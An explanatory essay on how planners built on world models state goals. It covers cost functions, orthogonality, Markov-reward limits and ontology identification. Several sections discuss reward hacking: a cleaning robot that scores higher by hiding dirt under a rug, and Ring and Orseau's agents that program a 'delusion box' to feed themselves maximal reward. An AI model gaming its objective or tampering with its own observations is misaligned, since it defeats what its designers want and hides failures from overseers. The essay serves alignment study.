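# Stating a goal in the terms of a world model: what a planner built on a predictor can and cannot be asked to pursue

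## How does a planner turn a predictor into an agent, and where does the goal enter?

An agent is a system that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal. One common way to build an agent starts with a predictor, or world model, which has no goal. It takes the present situation and a possible action and forecasts what will follow. A flight simulator, for example, computes where the aircraft goes after a given movement of the controls, whether the result is a landing or a crash.

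An objective and a planner turn the predictor into an agent. The objective is a function that scores each forecast outcome. The planner proposes actions, runs the predictor on each, and picks the one whose forecast scores best. The objective contains the goal, so one predictor can serve very different purposes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Both deliveries require much the same knowledge of wind, batteries and rooftops.

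Forecasts are often uncertain, so the general rule is to choose the action with the highest expected score:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ stands for an available action and $o$ for an outcome that the predictor can forecast. $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the predictor gives to that outcome if the agent takes that action, $U(o)$ is the score the objective gives to the outcome, and "arg max" picks out the action with the largest sum. Decision theorists call $U$ a utility function. Engineers often reverse its sign to get a cost and look for the lowest value. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), a paper on the physics of agents, treats this rule as part of agency and requires that an agent be able to build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of the alternatives, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected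 utility.

Suppose the drone has a short route over a windy ridge and a long route around it. The predictor gives the short route an 80% chance of an on-time delivery and a 20% chance of a crash. It gives the long route a 99% chance of a late delivery and a 1% chance of a crash. If the objective awards 10 points for on time, 6 for late and −30 for a crash, the short route has an expected score of 2 and the long one 5.64, so the drone goes around. If the crash score changes to −2 and the forecasts stay the same, the short route scores 7.6 and the long one 5.92, so the drone flies over the ridge.

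In the formula, $U$ is a function of the predictor's outputs, $o$, so the objective can refer only to these forecast variables. If the drone's predictor forecasts position, battery charge and time of arrival, the objective can reward punctuality but not the customer's enjoyment of the pizza.

Some AI research makes this division into parts an explicit design principle. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sketches an architecture in which a world model, a cost module and an "actor" are separate components. The cost module outputs a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's predicted discomfort. The actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest estimated future cost and outputs its first action. The separation is not quite complete, because another module, the configurator, adjusts both the world model and the cost to the task.

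### One cycle of planning

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that works this way. Its predictor learned what tends to follow each movement by training on under 62 hours of video of an arm moving about on a tabletop, along with a record of how the gripper moved from frame to frame. The training used no labels for which task the arm was attempting, whether it succeeded, or what reward it should get.

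An encoder, trained earlier on a much larger body of video, turns each camera frame into a latent, which is a list of numbers the model uses to represent the scene. No engineer chose what any of these numbers stands for. Here the latent is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, and the predictor forecasts the latent of the next frame rather than the picture itself.

To set a task, an operator supplies a goal image, a picture of the desired outcome, and the same encoder turns it into a latent as well. The cost of a sequence of movements is the distance between the forecast and the goal:

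$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $P$ is the predictor (no longer a probability), run forward through $T$ movements. It starts from the current frame's latent $z_k$ and $s_k$, the gripper's current position, orientation and opening. The goal image's latent is $z_g$, and the double bars sum the absolute differences number by number. The formula has no sum over possible outcomes because this predictor gives one forecast per plan.

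The planner begins each cycle by proposing candidate plans. In the experiments that *V-JEPA 2* timed, it drew 800 of them at random, each a single movement of at most about 13 centimetres. The predictor then forecasts the result of every candidate. If a plan has several steps, the predictor uses each forecast as the input for the next, and the resulting sequence of forecast states is called a rollout. The planner then scores each rollout. The cost above is a terminal cost, which applies only to the last state of the rollout, so two plans that end in the same forecast state score the same whatever happens on the way.

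Searching again near the best of the 800 plans works better than simply taking the top one. Planners usually do this with the cross-entropy method (CEM). It starts with a bell curve for each coordinate of each action, centred on zero, and samples plans from these curves. It keeps the few plans that score best, shifts and narrows the curves to fit them, and samples again. On the robot arm, the planner repeats this for ten rounds and then uses the centres of the curves as its plan. One decision took 16 seconds on a single graphics card. With a video generator as the predictor, it took four minutes, even with a tenth of the samples.

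The arm then carries out only the first movement of the plan, the camera takes a new frame, and the planner starts over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls discarding the rest of the plan crucial, because new observations let the controller correct its planning errors. Those errors grow with the length of the rollout, since each step builds on the mistakes of the one before.

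Longer plans mean a larger search. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, give the standard settings for DINO-WM, a latent world model that researchers test on pushing a T-shaped block into position. A plan is a list of 50 numbers. CEM samples 300 plans, keeps the best 30 and repeats this 30 times, which makes 9,000 rollouts, and 9,000 scores, in one planning round. (This controller executes the whole plan before it replans, for up to three rounds.)

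The goal enters the search only through the scores. CEM uses these only to sort the plans, so two objectives that sort them in the same order produce the same behaviour. In the drone example, the size of each score mattered as well as the order, because the planner averaged over chance outcomes. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes a planner where the goal image likewise enters through the terminal cost, so a new image sets a new task without retraining the predictor. The paper contrasts this with designs that learn a reward predictor or a policy alongside the world model. In those designs, some learned components also depend on the goal, so changing it may mean adapting them too.

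Each part can also fail separately, which is some evidence that the division is real. Yin and colleagues kept the predictor and the cost of three published systems fixed and changed only how CEM samples. The predictors read actions in blocks of five, but the standard planner drew all five independently, so the random differences within a block largely cancelled out and the search rarely tried large, sustained movements. Drawing one decision per block cut the failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the reported failures came from the search. The other 61 may include further search failures, wrong forecasts, and correct forecasts that the cost ranked badly, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

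*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of the predictor in a family of robot world models from Meta with up to eight billion parameters. After training on two-step rollouts, bigger models did not reliably beat smaller ones at making a simulated arm reach around an obstacle. When the last phase of training used ten-step rollouts, performance rose steadily with computing power. On a real arm, with one goal image per task, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50% and completed a pick-and-place in 27%.

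AIXI is the theoretical extreme, an idealized agent that always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with more weight on the simpler ones. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derived it by replacing the unknown probabilities in the standard equations of decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor. No computer can run AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's weighting of environments, though another agent may do better in a given environment. AIXI's objective is a sum of reward signals that it receives as part of its input, which limits the goals it can have. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalize the agent to other utility functions, partly because safety researchers may want a utility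 function that a user can specify and swap.

### Orthogonality and the argument from oracles

If goals enter at one point, perhaps any goal could be used. This view is usually called the orthogonality thesis, a name Bostrom (2012) gave it in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that an agent of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, which is one it pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

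Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In the terms used above, intelligence is the quality of the predictor and the planner, and the final goal is the objective. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still forecast and plan impeccably, which is enough for intelligence. There might also be moral facts that motivate every fully rational agent who understands them, but the thesis could still hold if a system can predict and plan superbly without being able to grasp those facts.

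Bostrom cautions that a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build.

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal as long as the goal does not refer to the agent's own intelligence and is of "feasible complexity". The complexity condition excludes a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time. He argues first for idealized agents, then for human-level ones, then for superintelligent ones.

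In section 4.2 of his paper, Armstrong describes a superintelligent agent with the same structure as the planners above. He uses "oracle" to mean a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world, including questions about the likely consequences of a decision. If someone can build an oracle, a human-level AI with some goal G could ask it what would result from each available action, then choose the action that best accomplishes G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong has argued earlier in the paper that, if human-level AI is possible at all, there is very little limit on what G can be. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence rules out G must therefore hold that oracles are impossible. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because any superintelligence has to forecast the consequences of its own actions, and if oracles were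 impossible, only systems with certain goals could have that general skill.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a version of this design for AI safety. The learned predictor would have no goals, and any agency would be placed in audited code around it or in human procedures, so that the goals of the whole system are visible. The paper leaves the design of a full agent of this kind to other work.

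In Armstrong's construction, the oracle supplies forecasts, while the human-level AI thinks of actions, asks the oracle about them and judges which would best accomplish G. The robot arm's evaluator (whatever computes the objective) uses subtraction, but here the evaluator is a system that Armstrong defines as doing any task at least as well as an average person. It would presumably compare a few well-chosen options rather than 9,000 random ones. It would also have only the oracle's answers to judge by, so it might not weigh a consequence it never asked about.

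Other parts of the paper require G itself to be measurable. When Armstrong discusses idealized agents such as AIXI, he writes that any "measurable" goal can be paired with a reward signal, and he uses the word again in his section on human-level AI. One construction there joins two subsystems, a hostage and a gunman. The hostage is a capable AI that cares above all about its own survival. The gunman punishes or erases it when it fails to serve the gunman's goals. Armstrong writes that the gunman need not be very intelligent; it only has to be able to establish whether its goals are being met. So the construction produces an AI with any goal that the gunman can check.

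In his sixth footnote, he writes that measuring a goal raises subtle issues with the symbol grounding problem, which concerns how a symbol inside a system, such as a variable named "human", comes to refer to actual humans. He adds, "We'll ignore these issues in the present paper." His subject is which agents could exist, and he leaves the practical task to designers. He warns that they may install a goal exactly and realize only later that it was not the one they wanted.

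A designer who has a predictor and a goal in mind cannot set measurement aside in this way. The designer needs to know whether anyone can state that goal in terms of what the predictor forecasts, whether those forecasts are latents, positions or an oracle's answers. The designer also needs to know whether a formula can score the forecasts or whether scoring them takes something closer to Armstrong's human-level AI, which in his argument already has G as its own goal.

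## Which goals can be stated over the variables a predictor forecasts?

Suppose a cleaning robot has a predictor that forecasts what its camera will show, and its owner wants a clean floor. Let $x$ be the full state of the room, including any dirt the camera cannot see. Let $y$ be the forecast image, and let $U(x)$ be the value of that state to the owner. The planner has only $y$ to work with, so its objective must be some function $g(y)$. This objective matches the goal exactly if

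$$g(y(x)) = U(x) \quad \text{for every state } x,$$

where $y(x)$ is the image that state $x$ produces. Such a $g$ exists only if $U$ takes the same value on all states that produce the same image. If a clean room and a room with dirt under the rug look identical but differ in value, $g$ gives them the same score, and at least one of them gets the wrong one.

"No dark spots in the picture" passes this test easily because it is a goal about $y$ itself. "No dirt on the floor" passes in a bare room where the camera sees every corner, but fails if a rug could hide dirt. The condition only has to hold for states that can occur, so if the floor under the rug starts out clean, the same objective can be exact for a robot that cannot lift the rug and wrong for one that can. Forecasting more variables also helps, because fewer states share a forecast. Forecasting the weight of the dust bag, for example,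 could distinguish many rooms that look the same.

When the condition fails, the best substitute is the expected value of the goal given both the forecast and the action $a$:

$$E[U \mid y, a] = \sum_x P(x \mid y, a)\, U(x)$$

A planner that scores each forecast this way and averages the scores over the forecasts gets the action's true expected value, provided the probabilities are right. But the formula requires $P(x \mid y, a)$, the probability of each state given the image and the robot's action. An image predictor gives only $P(y \mid a)$, the probability of each image given the action. Its forecasts would be the same whether swept dirt vanishes or sits under the rug, so the planner cannot use them to determine which is true.

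### Sweeping the dirt under the rug

Suppose that in past data, 95% of the floors that looked clean were clean, and every floor that looked dirty was dirty. A designer might reasonably give a robot a reward of 0.95 for a floor that looks clean and 0 for one that looks dirty. The robot can either vacuum the floor or sweep the dirt under the rug.

| | Vacuum | Sweep under the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the floor looks clean | 0.90 | 0.99 |
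| Planner's score (that chance × 0.95) | 0.855 | 0.94 |
| Chance that a clean-looking floor is clean | 1 | 0 |
| True value | 0.90 | 0 |

The planner picks the rug. The forecasts are correct and the search found the highest score, so the fault lies in the objective.

The 0.95 figure was accurate for the past data, where presumably few people swept dirt under rugs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a proxy reward coherent when it equals the expected true reward given the proxy, and the 0.95 passes a similar test on the past data. It fails on the floors the planner acts on, because the planner chooses actions by their score, which changes the mix of actions that produce clean-looking floors.

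No function of the image alone gives the right behaviour here. An objective that scores clean-looking floors above dirty-looking ones ranks sweeping dirt under the rug (0.99) above vacuuming (0.90). Reversing that order puts vacuuming above sweeping, but ranks a visibly dirty floor higher still.

A function of both the image and the action can distinguish vacuuming up dirt from sweeping it out of sight. It awards 1 if the floor looks clean after vacuuming and 0 if it looks clean after sweeping. This is easy with two actions that already have names, but the planners described earlier sample hundreds or thousands of movement sequences, and nobody labels each one as vacuuming or hiding dirt. To score these sequences, the evaluator needs some model of where the dirt goes.

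The designer can also make the forecast longer, so that every plan ends with the robot lifting the rug and looking underneath. Any hidden dirt then appears in the last predicted image, where an objective over images can penalize it. The predictor needs training data in which someone lifted rugs after sweeping, and the designer has to anticipate other hiding places, such as the space behind the sofa.

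### Goals about inputs and goals about the world

The same problem affects AIXI, the idealized agent from the previous section, despite its unlimited computing power. Each of AIXI's hypotheses about its environment is a program that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. One of those programs might simulate a whole house, with the dirt and the rug, but AIXI's objective uses only the rewards that program outputs.

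AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Orthogonality Thesis* that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, can pursue only direct functions of its sensory data. He adds that it would not be easy to rework the design to pursue, say, large diamonds in the environment. He does not count this against the orthogonality thesis, which does not require every design to work with every goal.

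In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examine how agents with goals over their inputs behave when they can tamper with those inputs. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. The box is a program that can change each observation before the agent receives it, and the agent writes the program as part of its action. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

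A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximizes a reward that arrives with its observations, can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the existence of such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would get perfect rewards in every world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

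$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, the threshold is two thirds, and exploring the environment can push $p$ above that.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents do much the same. A goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but its goal is a condition on its observations, so it programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that meets the condition. A prediction-seeking agent is scored on guessing its next observation, so it makes the box output something easy to guess. A knowledge-seeking agent is scored on ruling out hypotheses about its environment. It gains little from observations it has written itself, so it does not use the box consistently. A goal over inputs therefore does not always lead to self-deception, but a goal of pure curiosity is of little use to someone who wants a particular outcome, such as a clean floor. Ring and Orseau present most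 of these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy, based on a mental model built from past observations. Because he wants the dogs to be well, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

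The proposed agent works in two steps. It first finds the most probable model $q$ of its environment, given its history $h$ of observations and actions, with simpler models favoured in advance. It then scores the model's hidden states:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, and $u_q$ scores that history together with $h$. This is the expected value $E[U \mid y, a]$ from above, with the model's hidden states in place of the true state of the world. Hibbard explains that actions have to be included because otherwise the agent could not take into account that some of its actions stop it from observing the environment.

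Hibbard tests the idea on a small environment with three hidden on/off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent observes $s$ and $v$, and has a delusion box that can overwrite both observations with values the agent chooses. It scores 1 whenever it sets a certain action to match $r$, which it never observes. Since $r$ always equals the previous value of $s$, the agent can work out $r$ by watching $s$. At each step $s$ has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern, so an agent that overwrote its observations would slowly lose track of $r$. He proves that an agent with the correct model leaves the box off.

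The proof covers only this example. It also relies on the 1% of randomness, because an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to look in a fully predictable environment. Another difficulty is that the designer has to write the goal before the model exists. Hibbard's solution is to write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", that software later matches to a structure in the learned model. He assumes that algorithms for this matching are available and accepts that a description may match nothing. Finding such structures in a real neural network is itself a hard research problem.

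The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short discussion of the same proposal, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Similarly, if nobody ever lifts the rug, a model in which swept dirt disappears explains every image the robot has seen, and it may well be simpler than a model that keeps track of the dirt. An agent of Hibbard's kind could then learn the simpler model and give sweeping dirt under the rug the maximum score. His proposal lets the objective refer to hidden things, but only if the predictor's observations have led it to represent them.

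Wyeth and Hutter take a more general approach, with a version of AIXI that accepts any continuous utility function over histories of actions and observations and needs no reward signal. Continuity means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

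Because the histories include actions, a utility function of this kind can give 0 to every history in which the robot sweeps dirt under the rug, but it still cannot refer to the dirt directly. Hibbard's weighted average is also a function of the history, so it could serve as the utility function if it is continuous, but someone would have to supply the model and the matching.

Yudkowsky's article also reports a worry that goals about the world might be impossible to build into a powerful system, which it attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, "if we're quoting him correctly". The worry is that only some goals, perhaps none of them good for humans, would stay stable in a powerful AI system that reflects on itself. One possible reason is that such a system retrains parts of itself, and this retraining may be possible to supervise adequately only when the goal is a direct function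 of sense data. A cleaning robot can check after every attempt whether the floor looks clean, but it has no such check for dirt hidden under a rug. According to the article, this is not Christiano's leading hypothesis, but he gives it significant probability. The worry applies less to an evaluator that is a fixed formula, because it is not retrained. For a learned evaluator, someone would have to look under the rug often enough to provide correct labels.

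### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

Even if the forecast variables include everything the goal refers to, the form of the objective can still be too narrow to express the goal. Reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a reward at each step and adds these up, often with less weight on later steps. The reward is called Markov if it depends only on the latest step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of such a reward.

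*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, the environment has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states.

Suppose a robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, and can vacuum or mop in each. The owner accepts any fixed routine that uses each tool in exactly one room, so the robot can vacuum the kitchen and mop the hall, or the reverse. Under a Markov reward, a routine's total is a kitchen part plus a hall part, and each part depends only on the tool used in that room. The two acceptable routines together contain the same four parts as the two unacceptable ones (vacuuming both rooms and mopping both rooms). The two pairs therefore have the same combined total, so the acceptable routines cannot both have higher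 totals than the unacceptable ones.

Adding a little memory to the state solves this problem. If the state also records which tool the robot used in the previous room, a reward of 1 for switching tools is enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, small automata that add just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markov one. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves a similar result for a monitor that runs alongside the environment. An agent that sees both the current state and the monitor's state can pursue the history-dependent goal optimally without any other memory.

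A planner that scores whole rollouts can check which tool the robot used and where. The robot arm's planner in the previous section could not, because its terminal cost depends only on the last forecast state.

These failures also occur in tasks drawn at random. Abel and colleagues tested such tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Their algorithm can efficiently find a suitable reward or show that none exists, but only when the environment is known. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

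Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward exists. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

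- The preferences rank every pair of options.
- They contain no cycles.
- They do not change when the same alternative is mixed into both options with the same probability.
- If one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Under the fifth axiom, adding the same first step to two histories leaves the strength of the preference between them unchanged, apart from a discount that depends only on that step. The owner's wish about the tools violates this axiom because a discount cannot reverse a preference, and hers reverses with the first step. She prefers vacuuming in the hall after the robot has mopped the kitchen, but mopping there after it has vacuumed the kitchen. If a goal satisfies only the first four axioms, a suitable reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history.

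Bowling and colleagues also separate "subjective" goals, where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, from "objective" goals, which belong to a designer who may have to supply the reward from outside. A clean floor under the rug is an objective goal. Abel and Ho (2026) write in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that when an agent has only a stream of observations, its wants "must manifest in terms of steering the agent's observable experience". The theorem shows how to turn preferences over histories into rewards, but it does not give the robot access to anything missing from its history.

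Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three kinds of goal that people often have. They set a strict standard, under which a reward expresses a goal only if it ranks all policies correctly. (If it only has to make one chosen policy optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable Markov reward always exists.)

They first consider goals that combine several rewards. A single Markov reward can express such a goal only if it amounts to a fixed weighted sum. This excludes, for example, making the worst-off person's expected benefit as large as possible. Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that has time to clean one bedroom. Cleaning Ann's room benefits Ann by 1 and Ben by 0, and cleaning Ben's does the reverse. If the robot flips a fair coin, each can expect 0.5, so the coin flip is better under this goal than choosing either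 room outright. But the expected score of the flip is the average of the scores of its two results, so it cannot be higher than both. This limit applies to expected-score planning in general, since no score that depends only on which room gets cleaned can make the planner prefer the coin.

Risk aversion is less of a problem for planners. Someone might prefer a certain total reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11 and a 50% chance of nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that, with the discount factors people normally use, no Markov reward reproduces the standard formulas for risk aversion on every possible history. A planner that scores whole rollouts can reproduce them, for instance by using the square root of each rollout's total reward as its score. The certain 5 then scores about 2.24, and the gamble averages about 1.66.

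They also discuss goals about what is possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The robot does not have to return, but it must always have a way back. In any one environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and penalize all the others, but no single reward does this correctly in every environment. A planner has an advantage because it can run its predictor on actions it does not intend to take. At each state in a rollout, it can search for a way back and lower the score if it finds none. An objective can therefore use forecasts of both what will happen and what could happen, though a mistake in the predictor could make it seem possible to return from a state when it is not.

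More expressive objectives are usually harder to optimize. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that was both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. Arbitrary scores on whole histories can express many goals, but they are generally intractable to optimize. CEM can use them because it requires only a score for each finished rollout. However, it is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and the number of possible plans grows rapidly with their length.

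## What happens to a goal when the model it was written for changes?

An objective over a model's hidden states, like the one Hibbard proposed, can refer to things the camera does not show. But it uses the terms of one model, which may change when engineers retrain it on new data or when an agent that keeps learning replaces it with a better one. If the objective counts objects of a certain type and the new model has no such type, the planner has nothing to count.

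### A goal that looks easy to define

The standard example, from *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), is the problem of specifying a program that, given practically unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. A history of the universe scores higher the longer its carbon atoms spend in this arrangement. If a program with this goal still goes wrong, the complexity of human values cannot be the reason.

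Even this definition seems to have needed a correction. A reader, Malcolm Ocean, quoted it as requiring three neighbours and asked whether it should be four. Carbon atoms in graphite have three, so a program with that definition would have filled the universe with graphite.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an AI alignment website, uses the example of diamonds to show what can go wrong even when the definition is right. A model's ontology is the set of terms it uses to describe the world, such as pixels, rooms or atoms. Ontology identification is the problem of tying a goal to the right parts of a model whose terms are unknown or may change. A programmer may not know where diamonds appear in the model or what they are ultimately made of.

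AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, so the programmer cannot even find the diamonds in them. In Arbital's example, one program might predict the camera's images by simulating a universe that contains a superintelligent civilization and getting that civilization to guess the next image. To count diamonds, the objective would have to find the civilization inside the program and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilization had already estimated how many diamonds there are in the world outside.

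### AIXI-atomic

Arbital therefore imagines a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses all have a readable format. Its designers live around 1900 and know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent works as follows:

1. It considers only hypotheses that are complete simulations of a universe of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to.
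2. It gives each of these universes a starting probability.
3. It uses a fixed rule to convert each simulated universe into predicted camera data, for instance from the simulated photons that strike the camera. It then updates the probabilities on what the camera really shows.
4. For each available action, it counts the type-6 atoms bonded to four other type-6 atoms in every simulated future, and averages the counts by probability.
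5. It takes the action with the highest expected count.

Step 4 needs only a few lines of code, because every hypothesis uses the same format. The goal also refers to diamonds in the world rather than to camera images, so holding a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera doesn't increase the count. The thought experiment assumes the agent has a computer big enough for all this, and classical laws patched to reproduce everything scientists had observed by that time.

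Now suppose the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A universe made of indivisible atoms cannot contain these phenomena directly, but it can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. According to *ontology identification*, a technical tutorial on the same problem, the simplest remaining hypothesis is probably that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum world and sending the results to the agent's camera. A physicist would find this absurd, but the agent has no hypothesis in which the world itself is quantum.

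On this hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are patterns in the computer's memory, not type-6 atoms bonded to four others, so they score nothing. Only diamonds in the outer universe, where the computer is, count, and the agent picks its actions to increase those. Arbital adds that the resulting behaviour is not obvious, but there is no reason to expect it to be diamond-making.

Giving the agent more hypotheses does not help if the objective stays the same. In the tutorial's second version, the agent can also consider quantum universes, but its objective finds no type-6 atoms in them and returns 0. Suppose the agent becomes 99.9999% sure that the world is quantum. The expected score of an action $a$ is then

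$$0.999999 \times 0 \;+\; 0.000001 \times E[\text{diamond} \mid a, \text{atomic universe}].$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the choice depends only on the second, however small it is. The agent therefore acts as if its beliefs about physics were false, even though they are very accurate. Replacing the 0 with any other constant would not change the agent's choice.

### Rebinding

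A person who wanted diamonds in 1900 and then learned about protons would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and would still want diamonds. Redefining a goal's terms in this way, after a new model has replaced the one they referred to, is called rebinding. According to Arbital, nobody had a formula for making an agent do this sensibly.

Rebinding sometimes requires a choice that the original formula doesn't settle. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight, and designers who had never heard of neutrons could not have specified whether it counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons, but he could write that only because he already knew about them. Arbital argues that for a term like "person", such choices decide questions of value.

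A change in the model can break a goal even when the agent has learned no new physics. According to Arbital, an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of. In today's learned planners, retraining is enough to cause the problem. If an engineer stores the robot arm's goal as the latent of a goal image and then retrains the encoder, the stored numbers no longer stand for the same scene. An engineer who has kept the image can run it through the new encoder to restore the goal, because the image does not depend on the model. A goal written directly over the latents, such as a high value in one cell of the grid, cannot be restored this way.

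Cases also differ in difficulty. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers have treated a range of problems as one, though each needs its own methods. One large group concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides up the world. Going from atoms to nuclei is a change in granularity that is fairly easy to handle, because each old carbon atom corresponds to an identifiable thing in the new model. If the new model had no counterpart for a term in the goal, even a patient designer might not know how to rewrite the goal.

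*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, uses ontology change to argue against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis. If an agent expresses its goals in an ontology, and that ontology changes as the agent becomes more intelligent, then intelligence and goals are correlated. The essay's larger argument is that competition favours agents whose goals involve becoming more intelligent.

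The correlation follows only if a change of ontology usually changes the goal. For people, this varies. Physics students rarely change their taste in music after learning that solid objects are nothing like what they imagined, but someone who stops believing in God may reorganize their whole life. AIXI-atomic differs from both cases because its formula stays the same while its behaviour loses all connection with what the designers wanted. Still, the essay has a point that if nobody can reliably rebind a goal, an agent that keeps that goal while its model improves will be hard to build. Such an agent may still be possible in principle, which is all that Bostrom's version of the thesis requires.

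### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method of rebinding for small models. An agent is in what he calls an ontological crisis when its goal is defined on its old model but it now believes a new one, and it cannot plan until it has translated the goal. His example is an agent that should keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms.

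De Blanc notes that a goal defined over observations would avoid the crisis, because observations stay the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because the builder cares about the environment itself.

His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then produces an observation. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ must have the same actions and observations, but they can have different states.

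The goal is a score $U_0(i)$ for each old state $i$. The method looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each new state $j$ to a probability distribution over old states. The translated goal is the average old score under that distribution:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U_0(i)$$

De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states are irrelevant. If the models are nearly identical in structure, $\phi$ should match their states nearly one to one. To find such a map, he also introduces a second one in the opposite direction, written here as $\psi$, and chooses both to minimize

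$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

Here $T^x$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $x$, and $A$ is the table of observation probabilities. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states. It measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from another, and it is zero when they agree. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the last two terms that does not fit the sizes of the tables. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

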